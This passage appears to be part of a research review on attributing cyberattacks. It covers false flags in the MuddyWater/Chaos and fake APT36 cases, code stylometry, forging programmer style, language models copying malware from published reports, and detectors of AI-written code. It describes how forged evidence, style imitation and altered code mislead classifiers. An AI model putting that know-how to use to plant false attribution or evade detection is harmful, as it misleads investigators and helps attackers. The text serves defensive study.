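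Criminal services often have many customers on one server. JUMPSEC found that MuddyWater and the ransomware group LeakNet used the same malware and control server, but their copies contained different customer details. Rapid7 doesn't show that moonzonet had only one user.

Rapid7 also cites the attackers' use of Teams to pose as IT support, which MuddyWater had done throughout 2026. But Rapid7's profile of Chaos describes criminals who pose as IT support and persuade victims to open Quick Assist, Microsoft's remote-help program. The attackers in this intrusion used a fake Quick Assist page. The method fits both groups, so it hardly helps to tell them apart.

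There is better evidence that MuddyWater uses criminal tools in general. JUMPSEC studied files from an attackers' server that anyone could browse. The files included code comments in Farsi, lists of Israeli internet addresses, and a script that installed malware from TAG-150, a Russian-speaking supplier. JUMPSEC concluded that MuddyWater was TAG-150's customer. In *The Water Is So Muddy That You Can’t See Clearly*, the analyst k3yp0d (2026) used data from the security company SentinelOne to describe two patterns linking MuddyWater to criminal malware. In some intrusions, the criminal malware came first, and someone using known MuddyWater servers then took over. In others, MuddyWater's own malware came first, and the operators installed the criminal tool by hand.

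This makes it more plausible that MuddyWater would work under a ransomware brand. It also makes shared tools weaker evidence of who is responsible, because MuddyWater and ordinary criminals may be buying from the same supplier. k3yp0d sees a strong connection between the criminal cluster and MuddyWater but doesn't equate them. JUMPSEC likewise says that finding the malware alone doesn't prove MuddyWater was involved, and relies on customer details inside it. It links those details to the group partly through an "Amy Cherne" certificate that it says was also used to sign Stagecomp, but Check Point's list has no Stagecomp file signed in that name.

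In an earlier case, in October 2025, attackers using the Qilin ransomware brand stole data from Shamir Medical Center in Israel. Check Point Research reports that Israeli assessments later pointed to Iranian actors. Rapid7 connects MuddyWater to an attack on an Israeli organization under the Qilin name in late 2025 and suggests that the group switched to Chaos after the public attribution. Rapid7's explanation is plausible, but Check Point's account of the hospital attack doesn't name MuddyWater.

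Stagecomp and the server are the main reasons to suspect MuddyWater rather than an ordinary Chaos affiliate. Moderate confidence seems reasonable, since the case depends heavily on earlier attributions that Rapid7 does not explain.

### Whether Chaos was only a disguise

Even if MuddyWater carried out the attack, the connection to Chaos may have been real. The data appeared on the gang's site, so somebody with access to it must have helped or taken part. MuddyWater could have joined as an affiliate. Beek told SC Media that the attackers might have used Chaos as cover, worked with one of its affiliates, or made money from crime while also serving the Iranian state.

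Other cases give these explanations some support. According to The Record's *Iranian government hackers using Chaos ransomware as cover, researchers say*, the FBI had seen Iranian hackers work with ransomware affiliates for a share of the payments. Law enforcement agencies had also seen government hackers use their official access to make money on the side. The certificate and server may identify the operator, but they don't show whether that operator wanted the ransom, so Rapid7's description of the attack as a "false flag" goes further than its evidence.

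A ransomware brand is weak evidence of who carried out an attack, even when no government is involved. Microsoft's *Beyond the ransomware* (2026) describes an affiliate, Storm-2570, that used consistent tools and techniques in attacks involving four brands: Qilin, DragonForce, Anubis and BERT. An analyst who sorted these attacks by brand could have counted one affiliate as four.

### The fake APT36 ransomware

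In September 2026 the security company K7 described a much cruder use of another group's name. *From KMS Auto to Scareware* (Sudhan, 2026) traced the infection to KMS Auto, a tool for using Microsoft products without a licence. A cryptocurrency miner appeared next, followed by two legitimate remote-control programs. After several days the victim received what looked like ransomware.

IntelFusions' *Fake APT36 ransomware locks screens but encrypts nothing* (2026) describes a program that displayed "pakistanware by APT36" and changed the wallpaper to a Pakistani flag. APT36 is the Pakistani spy group whose "vibeware" Bitdefender classed as AI-generated. The program's metadata also contained the group's name, and its icon was another flag.

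K7 found no encryption code. The ransom note had no amount, deadline, payment address or contact details, so the victim could not have paid. K7 also found no sign of data theft or a targeted attack on an organization. It called the evidence for APT36 inconclusive and thought the incident looked more like a hoax or a minor prank.

Neither this supposed ransomware attack nor the Chaos one involved encryption. But the Chaos attackers had stolen real data and could get it onto the gang's site. Only a name and some flags, which anyone could have added, connected the fake ransomware to APT36.

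### Forged, borrowed and claimed evidence

These cases involve different kinds of misleading evidence, and investigators need different ways to test them.

| Evidence | What makes it misleading | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged | Someone made or altered the trace to give false information | The Lazarus header in Olympic Destroyer | Compare it with the rest of the program |
| Borrowed | The trace is real, but someone other than its usual owner is using the tool, server or certificate | Turla's use of Neuron | Find out who controlled it at the time |
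| Claimed | The attacker simply uses a name | The APT36 label | Look for something that only the named group could have provided |

The Chaos name is harder to classify. The attackers at least claimed it, and the publication on the gang's site suggests that they also borrowed the gang's services. If they were regular affiliates, though, the name was accurate but didn't identify them.

The categories describe where the evidence came from, not why it was there. The group TigerMilk borrowed evidence when it signed its malware with Stuxnet's expired certificate, probably to cast blame. Turla may have borrowed the Iranian tools just because they were useful.

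An attack that uses another group's tool is especially hard to attribute because studying the tool more closely can make investigators more certain of the wrong answer. Every correct test of Neuron's origin would point to Iran, even when Turla was using it. AI models create a similar difficulty when skilled and unskilled attackers use the same one. To identify the operator, investigators need connection logs, account records or intelligence about the people involved, which a copy of the malware usually doesn't contain.

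## Identifying programmers by style, and tests of deliberate imitation

*Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry* (2026), a survey of the field, defines stylometry as the quantitative study of individual writing style. Code stylometry applies this to software to identify who wrote a program. Programmers can solve a problem in many ways, and each of them tends to repeat certain choices. If the choices in an anonymous program match someone's known work, that is evidence that the same person wrote both, unless somebody was imitating them. Code stylometry doesn't identify who used the program, which may be a different group. Turla, for example, attacked networks with Neuron, which another group had written.

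### How a classifier learns a programmer's style

In *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (2015), Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues described a method that later researchers used as a benchmark. It measures three kinds of features in source code, the text a programmer writes, including layout and lexical features. Layout features describe spacing, such as whether lines begin with tabs or spaces. Lexical features describe words and symbols, such as the names a programmer chooses, how often "while" appears, and the number of comments relative to the file's length.

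Syntactic features describe how the parts of a program fit together. A parser reads the code and builds an abstract syntax tree, a diagram in which each point, or node, stands for one element of the program. For example, an instruction to stop if a number is negative becomes an "if" node with one branch for the comparison and another for the stop instruction. The method records the tree's depth, how often each kind of node appears and which kinds are connected. Connected pairs of nodes were the most informative features of all. Changing the spacing or comments does not change the tree.

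Each file becomes a long list of numbers. For 250 programmers with nine files each, the list had about 120,000 entries, many of them counts of words that few people used. A rare word may appear in only one person's files by chance, and a classifier could mistake it for a habit. The researchers therefore kept only features with some information gain, which is

H(A) − H(A | M).

H(A) is the uncertainty about the author before looking at feature M, and H(A | M) is the average uncertainty remaining afterwards. With four equally likely authors, the uncertainty is 2 bits. If two always use tabs and the other two always use spaces, checking the indentation leaves 1 bit, so the gain is 1 bit. The researchers identified 928 important features, of which 44 per cent were syntactic, 1 per cent concerned layout and the rest were lexical.

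The classifier is a random forest, here a collection of 300 decision trees (unrelated to syntax trees). A decision tree is a series of tests that ends in an author's name. The first test might be whether most lines begin with tabs, and the next how often "while" appears. Training builds each tree from a random sample of the files and chooses each test from only a few random features, so the trees make different mistakes. For a new file, each tree predicts one author, and the classifier picks the author predicted by the most trees. Its confidence is the fraction of trees that predicted that author.

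A forest built this way always attributes a file to someone on its list, even if the real author isn't on it. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues dealt with this by rejecting any attribution with confidence below 15 per cent. They trained a classifier on code by 30 programmers and tested it on 420 files by 30 others. The highest confidence for any of these files was 14.7 per cent, so the threshold rejected them all. It also rejected six of 150 files by programmers on the list, four of which the classifier had attributed correctly. The result is encouraging, but the margin was only 0.3 percentage points and the test used a single group of outsiders.

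### Results on source code and compiled programs

The code came from Google Code Jam, an annual contest in which thousands of people solved the same problems. The shared problems matter because a classifier trained on one person's network software and another's games may learn to recognise the subject instead of the style. The researchers trained their classifier on each contestant's answers to eight problems and tested it on the ninth.

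With 250 programmers, the classifier named the right one 95 per cent of the time. It reached 98 per cent on a second group whose files solved different problems, though the subject of the code may have helped. With 1,600 programmers, accuracy was still 93 or 94 per cent (the paper gives both figures), compared with 0.06 per cent for random guessing. In a smaller test with 62 programmers, syntactic features alone gave 96 per cent, and all the other features combined gave 89 per cent.

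More skilled programmers were easier to identify. On seven easy problems, accuracy was about 96 per cent for contestants who went on to solve 14, and 91 per cent for those who solved only the seven. Style also seemed to last. A classifier trained on 25 contestants' code from 2012 correctly attributed 24 of 25 files from 2014, assuming nobody else had taken over their user names.

Malware investigators often have only the compiled program, which a computer can run but a person can't easily read. Compiling removes comments and layout, and often names too. *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2015; final version presented in February 2018) tested whether any style remained. Aylin Caliskan, who led the other 2015 study, worked with a partly different team this time. They translated each program back into machine instructions and then into rough source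 code. They built syntax trees from the rough code and mapped the order in which the program could carry out its instructions. This gave about 705,000 features for 100 programmers, and the team reduced the features to 53.

The classifier picked the right programmer from 100 candidates in 96 per cent of cases, and from 600 candidates in 83 per cent. With only one known program from each of 100 people, it still reached 65 per cent. Compilers can rearrange code to make it faster, but the strongest setting tested lowered accuracy only to 89 per cent. Removing leftover names from the programs lowered accuracy more, by 24 per cent.

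Style survives even though the reconstructed code looks very different from the original, because compilation changes the traces of style in regular ways that a classifier can still use. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between the original and reconstructed features was only 0.35. But when the researchers trained a model to predict the original features from the reconstructed ones, its predictions had an average similarity of 0.81 to the originals.

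Identifying a programmer by style from a compiled program depends on knowing how the program was compiled. The researchers assumed that an analyst would know the compiler and its settings, and they compiled the known programs the same way. Earlier work had shown that software can usually work out both from the code itself. An analyst who relied on the header of the Olympic Destroyer wiper instead would have used the wrong compiler for the comparison.

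When Caliskan and colleagues tried programs from outside the contest, accuracy fell to 65 per cent for 50 programmers on GitHub, a website where people share code, even though the team chose only projects with a single contributor. They also tested 13 programs by four members of a hacker forum whose private messages had leaked. The classifier correctly attributed all the programs by three members and gave low confidence to the fourth member's only program, which it had no basis for attributing. Four people are too few to show how well the method would work on criminals in general, and the authorship labels relied on what the members had said about their own work.

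The researchers did not test programs written by several people or programs that were heavily disguised, as malware often is. They thought stylistic analysis could contribute to attributing malware but was unlikely to provide a "smoking gun".

### What contest code leaves out

A contest entry normally has one author, who writes it quickly and without a company's style rules. *Git Blame Who?* (2017) called these "laboratory conditions". It used code fragments from GitHub instead, and relied on version history to assign individual lines to authors. According to a later summary of the study in *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize from Competitions to Classrooms* (Yemets and Horváth, 2026), single fragments were much harder to attribute than whole programs, but combining several from the same account restored high accuracy. A malware investigator may not know which fragments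 came from the same author.

Yemets and Horváth compared contest code with students' coursework at a technical university. They trained CodeBERT, a language model for code, to identify who wrote a program, and tested it on tasks for which the training data had no solution by that programmer. Some of their results appear below with those of the earlier studies.

| Code | Programmers | Correct author named | Random guessing |
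|---|---|---|---|
| Contest source code, nine files each (Caliskan-Islam and colleagues) | 1,600 | 93–94% | 0.06% |
| Compiled contest programs (Caliskan and colleagues) | 600 | 83% | 0.17% |
| Compiled GitHub code (Caliskan and colleagues) | 50 | 65% | 2% |
| Contest source code, most active contestants (Yemets and Horváth) | 1,000 | 70.7% | 0.10% |
| Contest source code, ten files each (Yemets and Horváth) | 1,000 | 11.3% | 0.10% |
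| Coursework, fixed assignments (Yemets and Horváth) | 690 | 0.2% | 0.14% |
| Coursework, open projects (Yemets and Horváth) | 812 | 0.06% | 0.12% |

On coursework, CodeBERT did about as well as guessing. Yemets and Horváth suggest several reasons. Students work from the same templates and examples, their programs are short, and beginners may not have settled habits. Some also copy or work together, so a submission may not be the work of the student named on it. The study didn't test these explanations separately.

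The fall from 70.7 to 0.2 per cent exaggerates the difference between contestants and students, because the students had submitted only about three programs each. Accuracy on contest code fell to 11.3 per cent when there were only ten files per contestant. But the amount of code doesn't explain the whole difference. In a related set of tests, going from five to 13 files per contestant raised accuracy from 53.5 to 93.7 per cent, while going from five to 15 files per student raised it only from 4.3 to 7.8 per cent.

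The choice of method may also matter. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, who used a random forest based on syntax trees, were far more accurate than CodeBERT with a similar number of files per contestant. Yemets and Horváth tried several kinds of neural network on the coursework, but not a random forest of this kind. Their results also varied between courses, and accuracy reached 37 per cent for one group of 500 students using Python. Coursework can therefore sometimes be attributed, but accuracy in a contest is a poor guide to accuracy elsewhere.

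Identifying who wrote malware poses some of the same problems as it does for coursework, since attackers share code and several people may work on one program. *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* (2026) also lists having few files and previously unseen authors as reasons for lower accuracy, and an investigator may face both.

The investigator also needs examples whose authors are known. Caliskan and colleagues noted that reliable labels for malware are hard to get. If the labels come from earlier attributions, a classifier will learn any mistakes in them. For example, a classifier trained before October 2019 might have learned to associate Neuron's style with Turla, although the program was very likely Iranian.

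### Programmers imitating one another

All these experiments assumed that nobody was trying to mislead the classifier. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had considered one simple kind of imitation and thought an analyst checking the result would easily notice it. Simko, Zettlemoyer and Kohno tested both the classifier and human analysts in *Recognizing and Imitating Programmer Style* (2018).

The researchers recruited 28 programmers, who studied code by two contestants and then tried to make one contestant's program look like the other's work. This produced 27 usable forgeries, which the researchers tested on three versions of the 2015 classifier, trained on the styles of five, 20 and 50 authors respectively. The five-author version made no mistakes on ordinary code.

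The programmers had no training in forgery and did not know how the classifier worked, but it attributed 61.1 per cent of their first attempts to the intended author. Seeing the classifier's output and trying again raised their success rate to 70.0 per cent. Hiding an author is easier than framing a particular person, and by the end the classifier failed to identify the real author in 80.0 per cent of cases.

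Simko and colleagues then asked 21 other people, mostly computer science students, to judge the forgeries. Each studied one author's style and decided whether that author had written each of 12 programs, four of which were forgeries. At first they did not know that any were forged. They judged 92.7 per cent of the genuine programs correctly but were fooled by the forgeries 56.6 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

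The researchers then warned the participants about forgeries and asked them to judge the same programs again. The forgeries now succeeded only 23.7 per cent of the time, but accuracy on the genuine programs fell to 76.2 per cent because the participants had become suspicious of small, meaningless inconsistencies.

The warning probably helped less than these figures suggest. It seems to have made participants more suspicious without making them much better at telling real programs from forgeries. In the second round, they could answer that the author had written the program, that someone else had, or that it was a forgery. For a forged program, the researchers counted both of the last two answers as correct, so someone guessing at random would have been fooled only a third of the time, compared with half in the first round. In a final task, participants saw a genuine program next to a forgery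 and did no better than chance at picking out the forgery.

Investigators who worry about false flags face the same trade-off. If they treated every inconsistency as planted evidence, they would expose more forgeries but also reject more genuine evidence.

Some forgeries fooled the classifier but none of the people, and others fooled people but not the classifier, so using both may be better than relying on either. Skilled attackers might do better than these volunteers, but they might also have a harder task, because the volunteers could read their target's source code and a spy group's is seldom available unless it leaks. Simko and colleagues didn't test whether the imitations would still work after compilation.

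*Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code* (2019) describes an automated attack on methods that identify who wrote a piece of code. In tests on code by 204 programmers, the attack reduced the accuracy of two such methods from over 88 per cent to 1 per cent. It could also imitate a developer's style well enough to cause false attributions.

### Copying a group's malware from a published report

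Imitating malware used to require someone who could program. In 2025, Flores, Huq and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro tested whether a language model could do much of that programming from a public report. *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?* describes the test, which used Trend Micro's own published analysis of malware from Earth Alux, a spy group active in Asia and Latin America. "Vibe coding" means describing a program in ordinary language and having a model write it.

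The resulting code resembled the original only as far as the report had described it. Someone with technical skill also had to work on it before it could function as malware. Robert McArdle, one of the researchers, told Assured Intelligence that more detailed reports made the job easier (Williams, 2025, *How ‘Vibe-Coded’ Copycat Attacks Could Muddy the Cyber Waters*). The news site heise concluded in *Vibe malware* that the technique would be more useful to groups that want to mislead investigators than to beginners.

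Flores and colleagues did not publish a measure of how closely the copy resembled the original or test whether it would fool an analyst or a classifier. Their experiment shows that a model can reproduce features from a written description, but not that it can reproduce a programmer's style. A report may include what a program does and which file names it uses, but it usually contains little about the many small choices that stylometry measures. A copy could therefore match a group's known indicators and still differ from the group's code in other ways.

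Investigators could therefore check whether a new sample has only the features that appear in public reports. If it has none of the unpublished ones, it may be a copy. The published links between Olympic Destroyer and the Bangladesh bank theft would have looked suspicious by this standard. But an attacker who has a sample of the real malware can copy features that no report mentions, as happened with the forged header. Real groups also change their tools, so a genuine sample may lack the unpublished features too.

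Flores and colleagues argue that copying is a problem only for people with a "primitive view of attribution" who rely on matching techniques or simple indicators. They recommend the Diamond Model, which considers the adversary, capabilities, infrastructure and victims together. McArdle told Williams that an attribution is probably right if investigators can link all four, but that people who only match files will now be wrong much more often.

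Someone who copies a group's malware doesn't automatically gain control of its servers or a reason to attack the same victims, so checking the servers and victims should expose many imitations. It wouldn't expose all of them. Turla, for example, had access to Iranian servers as well as Iranian malware. The adversary is also the part of the model investigators are trying to identify, so they can't use it as independent evidence without another source, such as an informant.

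A copy that misleads investigators may still be easy to stop. McArdle said that AI-written malware often repeats behaviour from earlier attacks. Behavioural detection looks at what a program does when it runs, so the rules that caught the original may also catch the copy, even if the defender doesn't know which group is responsible.

### Language models imitating individual writers

*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) tested more directly whether models can imitate personal style, using prose. The researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imitate people who had written emails at the energy company Enron, text messages, or tweets. For each target, they gave the model samples of that person's writing and a text by someone else to rewrite in the target's style. They tried four kinds of instructions, from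 a single sentence to a procedure in which the model compared several plans and drafts.

Zeng and Nini then used six methods of authorship verification, which tests whether a particular person wrote a text rather than choosing among several candidates. Three used statistics on words, characters or grammar, and three used neural networks. They converted each score into a log-likelihood ratio. A positive value means the text is more likely if the target wrote it, a negative value means it is more likely if someone else did, and a value near zero is little evidence either way.

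Most of the values were negative, so the imitations usually failed. One neural network, AdHominem, gave many values near zero and was the easiest to confuse. The more elaborate instructions worked no better overall than the single sentence. The methods generally rejected the imitated tweets most firmly and the imitated emails least firmly, though this varied by method.

Two of the statistical methods were slightly worse at rejecting imitations than at rejecting ordinary texts by other people, but some of the other methods were better at rejecting imitations. On the Enron emails, a neural network called LUAR had a 69 per cent higher rejection rate for GPT-4o's imitations than for ordinary texts by other employees. A rejection rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so LUAR must have rejected at most 59 per cent of the ordinary texts and wrongly accepted at least 41 per cent. LUAR was good at rejecting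 the imitations, but the difference is so large partly because it was poor at telling employees apart.

Zeng and Nini found that GPT-4o used a wider range of words than the people it was imitating and repeated itself less, which may explain the result. People tend to reuse phrases, so some of the methods may have been detecting machine-written text more than the target's own style. If so, they might do worse against a model that repeated itself as much as people do, or against a human imitator.

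Human imitators can also get the details wrong. Zeng and Nini describe the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife, Debbie, and then sent emails in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons and copied the habit, but forensic linguists found that he used them for a different grammatical purpose.

Zeng and Nini studied only what they call entry-level attackers. They did not train a model on a target's writing or let it use the verification methods' answers to improve its imitations. They tested only one model, which newer ones have since surpassed. No human readers judged the imitations, so an email that failed all six tests might still have deceived a colleague.

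The results don't transfer directly to code. A programmer must follow a programming language's rules and often reuses other people's work, so a program may contain fewer personal choices than an email of the same length. Simko and colleagues' volunteers succeeded much more often than GPT-4o did, but they were people imitating code, and the classifier they faced had to attribute the code to someone on its list, whereas verification methods can reject a text without identifying who wrote it.

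## Classifiers that separate AI-written from human-written code

Separating AI-written code from human-written code looks easier than identifying a particular programmer, because there are only two possible answers and researchers can generate as many AI-written examples as they need. The best detectors now score about 99 out of 100 on code similar to their training examples.

Human-written code comes from everyone who has ever programmed, and AI-written code comes from a set of models that keeps changing. Detectors' scores fall steeply on programming languages or types of software missing from their training data, which usually doesn't include malware.

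### How the detectors work

Most detectors are trained classifiers. The simpler ones use measurements such as word counts and syntax tree depth, much like the code stylometry used to identify programmers. Others start from a language model for code, such as CodeBERT, which learned what usually goes together in programs by filling in hidden parts of them. Researchers then train the model further on labelled examples to estimate the probability that a new file is AI-written. These models are small and often read only 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so researchers have to truncate longer programs or feed them in piece by piece.

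Another kind of detector needs no labelled examples. It uses a language model to measure how predictable the code is. When a model writes code, it mostly picks tokens that it rates as likely, while people more often pick something else. Fast-DetectGPT, a test of this kind, compares the tokens in a file with those the model might have chosen at the same points. Its score is

(L − μ) / σ.

The score is (L − μ)/σ, where L is the log probability that the model gives to the file's actual tokens, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probabilities for the alternatives. For example, if L is −100, μ is −130 and σ is 10, the score is 3. The file is much more predictable than the alternatives, which suggests that a model wrote it.

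Predictability is a weaker sign of AI authorship in code than in prose, because a programming language's rules dictate many of the tokens, whoever is writing. In *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Chauhan and Nur (2026) use this to explain why tests designed for prose do worse on code.

Researchers usually report a detector's performance as an F1 score, which combines two figures. One is precision (p), the share of files labelled AI-written that really are. The other is recall (r), which for AI-written code is the same as the detection rate. The formula is

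2 × p × r / (p + r).

They calculate F1 for human-written code in the same way and average the two. Macro F1 gives both categories equal weight, while weighted F1 gives more weight to the larger one. On a scale from 0 to 100, random guessing gets a macro F1 of about 50 if the categories are the same size, and less if they aren't.

### High scores on familiar code

Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *Droid*, released more than a million code samples in seven programming languages. The samples include general-purpose software, contest solutions and research code, and the AI-written ones came from 43 models. The team also trained detectors on them, and the smaller one reached a weighted F1 of 99.2.

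Existing detectors did much worse on the same collection. Fast-DetectGPT averaged 68 across the three types of code, and GPTZero, a commercial service, averaged 57. The researchers tested GPTZero on only a sample of the files because they had to pay for each use.

To test how much variety in the training data mattered, Orel and colleagues trained versions of their detector on one type of code each. The version trained on general-purpose software scored 99 on that type but 54 on contest solutions. The version trained on contest solutions scored 98 on contest solutions and 50 on general-purpose software.

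Changing the programming language usually lowered scores less, especially between similar languages. A detector trained on C and C++ scored 97 on C#, which has similar syntax, but 74 on Python. None of the collections described here includes PowerShell, a Windows scripting language that attackers often use.

The researchers also removed files that a parser couldn't read, files with fewer than six or more than 300 lines, and files whose documentation wasn't clearly in English. Malware analysts might well encounter such files. These filters might have excluded files like MuddyWater's, which have comments in Farsi.

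The human-written labels are not entirely reliable either, because some of the code was written after AI coding assistants became popular. The team therefore removed the 7 per cent of human-written samples that a trained classifier was least certain about. This may have removed some AI-written code, but also some unusual human code.

### Worse than guessing

In February 2026 several of the same researchers published a harder test, *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026). It contains two million samples, with AI-written code from 77 models, including newer ones, such as DeepSeek-R1, that work through a problem before answering. For the test of AI-written against human-written code, the researchers trained detectors only on contest solutions in Python, Java and C++, then tested them on other languages and types of software as well.

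All the trained detectors scored below random guessing, which got a macro F1 of 46. The best was a simple classifier based on word counts, with 43, and the best neural network scored 34. Fast-DetectGPT, which had no training examples to overfit, scored 45. The researchers also asked two general-purpose models directly, using 5 per cent of the data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, scoring 62 when told to reason step by step.

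The type of software mattered more than the language. The detectors' average score was 63 on contest code in familiar languages and 42 on contest code in new ones. On new types of software it was about 20, whether or not the language was familiar. Orel and colleagues note that research code often contains long explanatory comments and contest code seldom does. A classifier trained on contest code can therefore mistake a researcher's comments for a model's.

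The detectors seem to have scored below chance in large part because they labelled too much code AI-written, rather than because they had learned the difference backwards. Six of the simpler ones scored exactly 18.02, which is what a detector gets if it gives every file the same label and that label is right for 22 per cent of them. The researchers report that every detector labelled certain human-written files AI-written, so these six presumably gave that label to every file.

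This also weakens one of the paper's conclusions. No AI-written file got past all the detectors, which the researchers took as a sign that detectors recognise AI-written code well. But a detector that labels everything AI-written cannot miss an AI-written file, so including even one such detector in the analysis would have guaranteed this result.

### Choosing the cut-off

SemEval, an annual competition in language processing, used a similar test in 2026. The call for participation, *SemEval-2026 Task 13* from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), lists academic integrity, hiring and software security as reasons for wanting better detectors. According to one team's paper, *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), the training data for the main task contained 238,000 human-written and 262,000 AI-written solutions to algorithmic problems, about 457,000 of them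 in Python. The test data added five programming languages and two types of software.

The organisers' CodeBERT classifier for SemEval-2026 Task 13 scored 31. Ispas and Nisioi (2026), in *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, scored 74 with the same underlying model and came sixth of 81 teams. They trained it on two languages at a time and checked it on a third to see how it handled unfamiliar code. They also changed the threshold for calling a file AI-written, using different thresholds for different languages. They didn't measure how much each change contributed. Their classifier's error rate was still higher on new languages, at 20 per cent on JavaScript compared with 14 per cent on Java.

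Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, show how much the cut-off alone can matter. Their classifier scored 48 with the usual cut-off of 50 per cent, and 70 when they counted a file as AI-written only if the classifier gave it a probability of 100 per cent. The classifier ranked the files fairly usefully, but at the 50 per cent cut-off it labelled far too many of them AI-written.

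A malware analyst would find it hard to make the same correction. The competition organisers knew the right answers, so they could score each version a team submitted. A security company with thousands of unlabelled samples can change the cut-off but can't tell whether the new one is better.

Other teams' classifiers also mistook human-written code for AI-written code. Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues (2026), in *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, trained a classifier that scored 99 on familiar code. On new languages and types of software, it caught 88 per cent of the AI-written files, but only 22 per cent of the files it labelled AI-written really were.

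Chauhan and Nur did better, with a macro F1 of 99 on familiar code and 85 on the test. Their system missed 6 per cent of AI-written files and wrongly flagged 24 per cent of human-written ones, so it was about four times as likely to be wrong about human code, although they say it had no systematic bias toward either category. The paper also gives an overall accuracy of 89 per cent, which doesn't fit these figures. They recommend that a person review the result before anyone acts on it.

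The table shows how much some of these scores fell. The AICD Bench averages are low even on familiar code, partly because they include some very weak detectors.

| What changed after training | Detector | F1 on familiar code | F1 after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From general-purpose software to contest solutions | Smaller Droid detector | 99 | 54 |
| From C and C++ to Python | Smaller Droid detector | 99 | 74 |
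| New languages | AICD Bench average | 63 | 42 |
| New types of software | AICD Bench average | 63 | 20 |
| New languages and types of software | AICD Bench average | 63 | 21 |
| New languages and types of software | Chauhan and Nur | 99 | 85 |

### The same sign can point either way

In two examples from Chauhan and Nur, their classifier misclassified a very short human-written function as AI-written, apparently because it was concise and had no comments, and misclassified a model's function as human-written when it had a comment explaining almost every step.

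Malware analysts often draw the opposite conclusion and treat tutorial-style comments as a sign of AI. The security company Arctic Wolf, for instance, included such comments in its rules for identifying AI-assisted malware. Each interpretation may be right for the code it was based on, because people who write tutorials routinely explain their code, while malware authors have little reason to.

Code length is also unreliable. Ispas and Nisioi found that AI-written code in the competition's training data averaged 1,053 characters, compared with 600 for human-written code. The AI-written code was longer overall because most of the data was in Python. In C++ and Java, the human-written code was longer. A classifier that learned from Python to label longer code as AI-written would be wrong more often than right on Java.

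Planted evidence is also harder to assess because its effect on a classifier depends on the examples the classifier learned from, which the person planting it may not know. Someone who adds explanatory comments to make malware look AI-written may fool an analyst but push a classifier toward "human-written".

### Mixed and altered code

The smaller Droid detector's score on familiar kinds of code fell from 99.2 to 94.4 when Orel and colleagues added a category for code that people and models wrote together.

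The drop was much larger in AICD Bench, where classifiers had to sort files into human-written, AI-written, mixed, and AI-written but altered to look human. Half the test files for this task came from sources missing from the training data. The best classifier, based on a model called ModernBERT, got a macro F1 of 62. It recognised only 39 per cent of the mixed files and labelled another 58 per cent of them AI-written. This mistake may not matter much to an analyst who only wants to know whether a model was involved, but it does matter to someone who wants to know how much skill the attacker needed, because a person may have done the difficult parts.

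The same classifier correctly identified 77 per cent of the human-written files. It labelled 15 per cent as mixed and nearly all the rest as AI-written. Anyone who used it to count programmers who had help from AI would therefore include many who had none.

Most existing detectors also do badly on AI-written code that someone has altered to look human. In the Droid tests, GPTZero caught 10 per cent of such files and Fast-DetectGPT caught 48 per cent. M4 caught 73 per cent, but it also flagged 60 per cent of ordinary human-written code. The two Droid detectors each caught 92 per cent, but their training data included altered code from the same collection, so they might do worse on other kinds of alteration.

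Two papers give different accounts of results on CodeMirage, an earlier benchmark. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) reports that the F1 score fell from 95 to 65 on altered code. *AICD Bench* reports that some trained detectors stayed above 80 on altered code and on code from models not included in their training data. The papers may be describing different detectors, but both report a drop in performance.

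### Which model wrote the code

Some classifiers are designed to identify which model wrote a program. For *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) had 20 models each write ten programs for each of 250 web server tasks, or 50,000 programs in total. Choosing among five models from different companies, a classifier was right 98 per cent of the time. Among five OpenAI models, the best classifier was right 96 per cent of the time. Among all 20 models, accuracy was about 87 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing.

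Each task appeared ten times for every model, so a classifier might have learned to recognize the tasks as well as each model's coding style. In a test on 500 programs written for new tasks, accuracy fell by only one or two percentage points.

The method works partly because each model tends to organise programs in its own way. Tihanyi and colleagues measured how similar programs were in their dataflow, meaning how values pass from one part of a program to another. On a scale from 0 to 1, typical similarity was 0.40 for two programs by the same model and 0.19 for programs by different models. Changing a program's names and spacing does not change its dataflow.

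But every program in the study came from one of the 20 models. The classifier had no category for human-written code or for any other model, so it would name one of the 20 even if a person had written the program. The researchers also didn't test programs that someone had deliberately written in another model's style. They list such spoofing as future work.

Other tests with more varied code gave much lower scores. In AICD Bench, classifiers had to attribute code to a human or to one of 11 families of related models. The best macro F1 was 33. The average macro F1 across all classifiers was 15 for models in the training data and 5 for new models from the same families. The best classifier correctly labelled 99.6 per cent of human-written code, but it also labelled 48 per cent of the code from StarCoder models as human-written. Orel and colleagues suggest this is because StarCoder was trained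 mostly on code that people had published.

Classifiers in this task can also look accurate when they have learned very little. In SemEval's version, 88.4 per cent of the training samples were human-written. Chauhan and Nur trained a classifier that reached 88.4 per cent accuracy by labelling almost everything human-written, but its macro F1 was 9. When they gave more weight to the rarer categories, the F1 rose to 35 and accuracy fell to 79 per cent.

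Even a correct classification doesn't identify the attacker, since many people use the same model. It could still help the company that runs the model, which may have records of the accounts that asked for similar code.

### What compilation and obfuscation remove

All these benchmarks use source code. Attackers who write scripts may leave readable source code on a victim's computer, but investigators often have only a compiled program, which has lost its comments, its layout and often its names. Kupfer, Hader and colleagues found in *WWTC@UniA at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) that comments and other ordinary text in the code helped to identify which model family had written it.

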